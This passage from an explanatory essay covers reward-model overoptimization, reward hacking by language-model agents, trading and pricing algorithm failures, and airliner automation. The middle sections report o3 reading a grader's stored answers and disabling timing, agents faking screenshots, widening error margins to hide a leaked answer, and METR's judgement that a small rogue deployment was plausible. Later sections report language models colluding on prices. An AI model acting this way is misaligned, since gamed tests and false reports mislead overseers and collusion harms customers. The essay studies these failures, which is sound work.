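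Random error in the reward model can't explain the downturn by itself. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better, so true quality should keep rising with the score, though half as fast. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the downturn is that optimisation leads to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

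"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" complicates the finding by Pan and colleagues. It compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but in this experiment it did not exploit the reward model more. Its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between its score and its true reward was also almost the same. Enlarging the reward model did reduce the harm from optimisation, because β, the coefficient for the decline in true reward, fell steadily as the reward model grew.

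One likely reason for the difference is that the larger language model already wrote good answers before the optimisation began, whereas the agents in the simulations mostly had to learn everything from the flawed score. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that the formulas might fail for models that could do so.

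*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so the weaker models were easier to mislead.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. If *K* is the divergence (the square of *d*) and *M* is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of *K* or log *M*, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*, or they risk making the model worse. This means that optimising much harder against a learned score takes far more feedback. Doubling *K*, for example,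 requires squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this relationship closely.

### Language models that cheat on tests

The two 2022 papers studied systems that are now outdated. Pan and colleagues trained small networks in simulators, and Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, which dates from 2020. Since then, language models have become agents that write and run code for hours, and some can read the program that grades their work.

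METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported cases of AI models exploiting their scoring rules. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and most of its examples came from o3, an OpenAI model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

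METR found that o3 cheated in this way in 0.7% of its runs on a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, made up of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. The model was the same in both sets, so capability can't explain the difference. METR pointed out that o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

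Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no information about the purpose of a race, o3 could recognise what its users wanted, at least in some cases. When METR asked whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. This counts against the expectation that a smart machine will do what people mean. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. METR still called the behaviour it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the cheating was easy to spot.

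A year later, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least 16% of the apparently successful runs involved cheating. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents went beyond their task, deceived their operators, or both. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had done its job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

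The 16% is a share of successes, which makes cheating look more common than it is among all runs. If 100 runs include 21 honest successes and 4 successful cheats, cheating accounts for 16% of the successes but only 4% of the runs, or more if other attempts to cheat failed. But 16% is the relevant figure for a customer who sees only work that appears finished. The 44 incidents can't give a rate because METR gathered them from companies' public and private reports as well as its own tests.

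METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, and the agents that cheated did so to finish tasks.

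In June 2026, cheating became common enough to make a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR usually reports the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the result as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The lower figure put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. So two models with about the same ability when cheating is counted as failure apparently cheated at different rates.

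Evidence from developers is more limited, and some of it points the other way. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model gamed impossible tasks less often than the weaker Opus 4.6. It also describes kinds of reward hacking that earlier models had not shown. In one, the model reran unchanged code until it got a favorable timing by chance, and its notes included the phrase "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". A stronger model can therefore cheat less often but in ways its testers did not expect.

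### Training or capability

If capability alone drove reward hacking, the most capable models would do the most of it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the same office-like computing tasks, each with an honest solution and some tempting shortcuts. In one task o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It found a folder of grading data that the instructions didn't mention and copied the answers. Six of the models show the pattern:

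| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks of all 13 models and used no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 was almost as successful and used many exploits. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share a base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks but used exploits 23 times as often. Because all their training after the base model differed, the comparison can't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, but it makes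 model size an unlikely explanation.

Results from other model families also suggest that training matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that when models were trained to cheat on some coding problems, the cheating spread to other problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another. So no single cheating rate describes a model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from rates from different tests.

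Both trends make sense if capability determines which exploits a model can find and carry out, while training largely determines whether it uses them. Pan and colleagues kept the flaw fixed and trained every agent to exploit whatever it could, so stronger agents exploited more. Developers, however, can repair scoring rules and train against cheating between one model and the next, so a stronger model may behave better. The claim then holds for a given flaw but not necessarily for successive products.

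But people also give stronger models harder work. When Thaman made the honest solutions longer and more difficult but left the shortcuts unchanged, the exploit rate rose in all 13 models, though the rates are so low that the figures for any one model are uncertain. An employer who replaced V3 on standard tasks with Opus 4.5 on hard ones would see the rate rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, even though Opus 4.5 had the lower rate on both kinds of task.

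Length seems to have a similar effect. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but for the worst tenth of runs the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but a weak model can also produce a gap by trying and failing to make the features work together. Stronger models may have smaller gaps mostly because they are better at programming.

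Another weakness of falling rates as evidence is that testers can count only the cheating they detect. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring rule and then closing them. Thaman tried closing loopholes without retraining the models, by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking intermediate steps. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%).

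Most of the exploits therefore depended on access that the models didn't need for their work. An agent's access also limits whom it can harm. The boat could damage only a simulated race, and o3's false results could mislead only its testers. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test and broke into another company's systems.

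## Trading and pricing programs: harm from simple rules at high speed

Programs far simpler than OpenAI's agents had been doing damage outside tests for years. In 2010 and 2012, automated trading went badly wrong on US markets within minutes, and the rules at the centre of both events were cruder than Samuel's checkers program. So a machine doesn't need much capability to cause large unforeseen harm. With programs that set prices, however, the harm seems to depend on what the machine can learn.

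### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to end the day down 348. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

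Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

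High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon resold what they had bought. Each resale added to the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can become. Suppose other people trade *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times, counting the program's own sale. If the program settles at a steady rate of *s* contracts a minute, then

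*s = 0.09 × (B + k × s)*, so *s = 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × k)*

With *B* at 10,000, the program sells 989 contracts a minute if nobody resells them, 1,636 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than about eleven times, the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. In 14 seconds that afternoon, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

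The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in less than a minute. By then the remaining buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter or cancel orders. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to rise. The program kept selling as prices recovered, until about 2:51.

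Individual shares then had a second crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically after the sudden fall so that staff could check what was happening, and a significant number of firms then left the market. Some of the remaining orders were filled at "stub quotes", prices that dealers post only to satisfy a duty to quote something, and shares sold for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the starting price. The exchanges later cancelled those trades but let those below the 60% cutoff stand, including sales at half the earlier price.

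The regulators did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) says it was widely reported to be the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that its volume "was not large relative to the overall depth of the market", according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The same article puts the 75,000 contracts at about 1% of the day's trading, but the 13 minutes before the pause are a better comparison than the whole day. In those minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors who were reducing their positions, including the program, sold more than 80,000 on balance, while those who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Without the program, and with everyone else trading as they did, these sales and purchases would have been roughly equal.

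The fast traders don't appear to have malfunctioned. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, and found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change when the market fell. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. How the program sold is disputed. Nanex, a data company, argued that it never placed orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen later found that half its orders were of that kind.

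The same company had made another very large sale within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Market conditions may have been calmer during the earlier sale, but a program that took account of price could have slowed its selling as the price fell on 6 May, so a somewhat smarter machine would probably have done less harm.

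### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

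When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server with the flag set to "yes". Power Peg started running without its counter and kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 per customer order and 1,500 per second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

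From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit in under a second. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

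The SEC found that Knight's new code worked and that the trouble came from old code, Power Peg, which Knight had meant to delete. An essay published by Edge instead blames a bug in a new program, and calls the episode a preview of the dangers of autonomous software. But its larger point, that a mindless program can't notice it is doing damage, describes Power Peg well.

The loss was about $115 per trade. In the formula for expected harm, severity was modest, but the number of unchecked actions was enormous and the safeguards stopped almost none of them. An employee approving one trade every ten seconds would have let through 270 in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000, even if they never noticed a problem. Power Peg's loss was so much larger because of its autonomy and speed. It had almost no capability, and being able to count would have made it harmless.

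### Were these accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. The parts of such systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, which Perrow called complex interaction. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly and with little slack, so a local problem spreads before anyone can work out what it is. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

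The flash crash fits this account well. Tying sales to volume is reasonable when heavy trading means there are many buyers, but on 6 May much of the volume came from fast traders reselling the same contracts to each other. Each firm that paused its system acted prudently, but together these firms removed the buyers that everyone else needed. Unlike in Perrow's examples, where several components usually fail, most components in the crash worked as their owners had designed them to.

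Knight is a harder case. Its systems were tightly coupled, and nobody foresaw how decisions made in 2003, 2005 and 2012 would combine. As at Three Mile Island, people misunderstood what the system was doing and made things worse when they tried to fix it. But the event does not seem inevitable, since the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the eight servers could have prevented it.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that run hazardous, fast-moving systems with few serious accidents. They found that crew members on US aircraft carriers constantly check one another's work, and that even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if something looks wrong. Researchers in this tradition call these high-reliability organisations and stress learning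 from small failures before a large one happens.

Knight required no second check of new code in SMARS and had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could also send out bad orders.

The Berkeley group's reply applies less well to the flash crash, because nobody is in charge of a market as a captain is of a ship. Trading is also too fast for anyone to step in the way a sailor can wave off a landing aircraft. At 1,500 trades a second, overseers learn what the machines are doing too late to stop them, as Wiener warned. A good safety record may also owe something to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. None had ever detonated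 by accident, but he found so many close calls that he mostly sided with Perrow.

At such speeds, people have to build in safeguards beforehand, such as circuit breakers that halt trading after a large price move. The five-second pause in E-mini trading seems to have worked during the 2010 flash crash, though the market-wide circuit breakers didn't trigger. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges added a circuit breaker for individual shares, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. They applied it first to companies in the S&P 500, then extended it to about a thousand companies in September 2010.

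A circuit breaker reacts to prices, so it offers little protection to a firm that is buying shares by mistake while their prices barely move. Such a firm needs a pre-trade limit, which rejects an order before it reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring such controls, and the rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight's own compliance review had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

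### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Neither trading loss depended on a program that could learn, but pricing is different. Two competing shops would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Competition law usually targets firms that agree not to undercut each other. Economists have asked whether pricing programs could keep prices high without any agreement.

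Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each ran one firm and chose among 15 prices in every period, knowing only the prices both firms had charged in the period before. That makes 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, the program kept an estimate *Q* of the profit it could expect in the long run, and after every period it updated one estimate:

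*new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)*

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much it values future profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest *Q*. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

The pricing programs settled on high prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit a monopolist would make, their profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

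High prices last only if undercutting doesn't pay. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a four-firm version of the same market. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while its rivals stay at the monopoly price of 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for that period. If the rivals respond by pricing competitively, every firm earns about 0.08 per period. Two such periods cost the firm about 0.24, more than the 0.14 it gained.

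Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs had learned to respond in this way. They waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first ended up worse off as a result.

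In the same experiment, programs with no memory priced almost competitively because they couldn't punish a rival for last period's price. Short-sighted programs did too. When the researchers lowered *δ* from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and much of that 16% could have come from the limited choice of prices. Customers paid more because the programs could remember and plan, which supports the claim much better than either trading loss does.

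However, the programs learned very slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, although prices began rising much earlier. Some economists also suspect that high prices in such experiments can come from programs that stop exploring too soon. In this experiment, the punishments and the near-competitive prices set by programs without memory are good evidence against that explanation, but Lee describes the wider question as still disputed.

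Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of market with plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. They set higher prices when reminded to focus on long-run profit than when told that lower prices could increase sales, though neither text mentioned cooperation. To find out why, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced the model's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and the model then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than the originals. In a related simulation, where firms choose how much of each product to sell, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models divided the market between them.

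There is a human parallel in a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, cited by Fish and colleagues. It found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and got into more price wars. If the same is true of machines, customers may sometimes be better off when less capable ones set prices.

But collusion depends on more than capability. Lee ran markets of four firms using the cheapest models from four companies. Markets of Claude models captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini models 72% and DeepSeek models 24%. GPT models captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even a monopolist's and drove customers away. Lee had chosen models of roughly similar scale and cost, so the gaps probably come more from differences in training than in capability. Mixing models from different companies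 did not by itself reduce collusion.

Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion but can't show what the software learned. Lee summarises research by Assad and colleagues, which found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. One would expect this if the programs were responding to each other. Musolff found patterns consistent with tacit collusion among sellers on Amazon. But firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, and a fixed rule such as "match the other station's price" could also discourage undercutting without any learning.

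In the formula, learning raises the chance that an action does unintended harm, because each price set this way costs customers a little extra. Closer checking by the firm would not necessarily help, because a shop manager who approved every price by hand would see healthy profits and have little reason to object. At Knight, by contrast, the trades were ruining the company, so anyone there who understood what was happening would have stopped them.

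## Airliner automation: confused pilots and falling accident rates

Knight Capital's staff didn't clearly understand what their router was doing. Airline pilots sometimes lose track of their automation too, even though each airliner has two trained people watching it and their lives depend on it. Researchers have studied these lapses since the 1980s. Over the same period, airlines have automated more of the flying, and flying has become much safer.

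### How a flight computer surprises its pilots

An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Its mode determines what it does at any moment. In one mode, it descends at a rate the pilots chose; in another, it idles the engines and lowers the nose enough to hold a chosen speed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that pilots can change the mode with a button or knob, but the computer also changes it automatically, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or strays from a safe range of speeds.

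Their main example is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990, which killed 92 people. One of three ways to put the A320 into a mode called "open descent" was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. The pilot did this, apparently without realising how close the aircraft was to that altitude. The engines went to idle, and the computer held the selected speed by descending steeply, regardless of the altitude limits in its programmed route. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

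Sarter, Woods and their colleague Charles Billings called such events automation surprises, in which the crew finds the machine doing something they did not expect or failing to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, write that the risk is greatest when the machine acts without new instructions, the pilots do not fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it will do next. Crews usually notice the surprise from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, so they may have little time to recover.

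Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000 without updating the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft flew on and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the crew started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The percentages may be too high, because the questionnaire asked for accounts of such incidents, and pilots who had one to report had more reason to reply.

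In a second study, 20 pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300, and six had nearly finished training on it. Most managed routine tasks such as changing the route. But when Sarter and Woods asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Seven did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's signals. When the signal for the descent path failed, some took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display it had disappeared from.

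Such surprises seldom end badly. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found an average of three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases are typical, a pilot averages more than three years between surprises of that kind. Woods and Sarter credit pilots' skill at working around the machines, and add that a surprise becomes dangerous only in combination with other trouble, such as fatigue or an unusual approach. By their account, training managers told them that the most important thing to learn is when to turn the automation off.

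### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why pilots' skill might not last, though she wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

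Operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it and forget knowledge they don't use. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

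Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. And if the owners installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

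Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training. This complicates the idea that a more capable machine is a safer one. Suppose an autopilot fails on one flight in 10,000 and a well-practised crew recovers 99 times out of 100, so there is one crash per million flights. A better autopilot fails on one flight in 100,000, but its crew is out of practice and recovers only 95 times out of 100. The autopilot is ten times as reliable, but the crash rate only halves, to one per two million flights. If the crew's recovery rate dropped below 90%, the better autopilot would cause more crashes than the first.

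These invented numbers illustrate a real conflict. An audience member quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation complained that the industry expects crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand, yet normally makes them use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control or, where that is impossible, simulator practice. She warned, though, that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

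### The 737 MAX

Practice was no help with MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX, because Boeing hadn't told pilots that it existed. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors and pilots would need little retraining. In outline, it worked like this:

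1. It ran only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up.
2. It read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
3. If the angle was too high, it tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, which pushed the nose down.
4. If a pilot corrected this with the trim switches on the control wheel, it stopped, waited five seconds, and started again if the reading was still too high.

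Two full activations with little correction between them could take the tail close to its limit. An earlier design of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and acted only at high g-force. Boeing raised the 0.6-degree limit and dropped the g-force condition so that MCAS would also work at low speeds.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used two switches to cut power to the tail's motor and landed safely. The crew did not mention the nose-down commands or the switches in their written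 report.

Boeing then reminded pilots of the procedure for using those switches. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them after a sensor on their aircraft failed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel that controls the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total to 346. American investigators later argued that their Ethiopian counterparts had said too little about the crew's failure to control the speed. That may be fair, but a manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a system's failures should give them the information they need.

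A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic.

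The 737 MAX's MCAS software surprised pilots, but Boeing's engineers could have explained it to them in a few minutes. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, by contrast, the makers were surprised too. The first MAX crash, Lion Air, was foreseeable. After it, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, so the second crash was foreseen in general terms. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

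MCAS was even simpler than the selling program in the flash crash. A slightly more capable version that compared the two sensors would have detected that they disagreed and done nothing. A version that needed a pilot's approval for each movement would probably also have been harmless. Boeing's repair made MCAS somewhat more capable and gave pilots somewhat more control over it. MCAS now compares the sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can overcome by pulling back on the control column.

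### Accident rates by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations and gives accident rates as ten-year averages. The latest rates for the two older generations come from much earlier periods than those for the two newer ones, because few of the older jets still fly.

| Generation | Introduced | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights |
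|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with built-in limits | 0.04 (2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the wing and tail surfaces. The limits stop pilots from, for example, pulling the nose up until the wings lose lift. Generation 4 therefore gives computers the most authority over the pilots, and it has the lowest rate of fatal accidents. The A320 that crashed at Bangalore was a Generation 4 aircraft.

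Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025. It also counts the 737 MAX as generation 3. It leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, because investigators hadn't yet classified the cause. That crash killed 260 people. Counting it and the two 737 MAX crashes against generation 4 would narrow the gap but not close it.

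The MAX's overall accident rate is much lower than its rate before the repair, because most of its departures came afterward. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives it 0.27 fatal hull losses (crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone) per million departures, against 0.08 for the previous version of the 737. When regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, it had been in service for about 94 weeks and was making some 8,600 flights a week, so it had made at most about 800,000 flights. Two crashes in 800,000 flights is 2.5 per million, about the rate of the first jets.

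Across the industry, both total harm and harm per flight have fallen. Boeing reports that over the last two decades, departures rose by 22% from one decade to the next, while fatal accidents fell by about half. The figures vary a lot from year to year. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), citing the airlines' trade association, counts eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, including the Air India crash, and reports that deaths rose from 244 to 394.

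### How much of the credit belongs to automation

Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture. Comparing generations 3 and 4 removes some of these influences, because both flew in the same decade under much the same rules. But older aircraft tend to have different owners and do different work. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. An army helicopter collided with one, an engine came off a 34-year-old cargo plane, and a 32-year-old cargo plane veered off a runway and hit a ground vehicle. Fly-by-wire limits probably would not have prevented any of these accidents.

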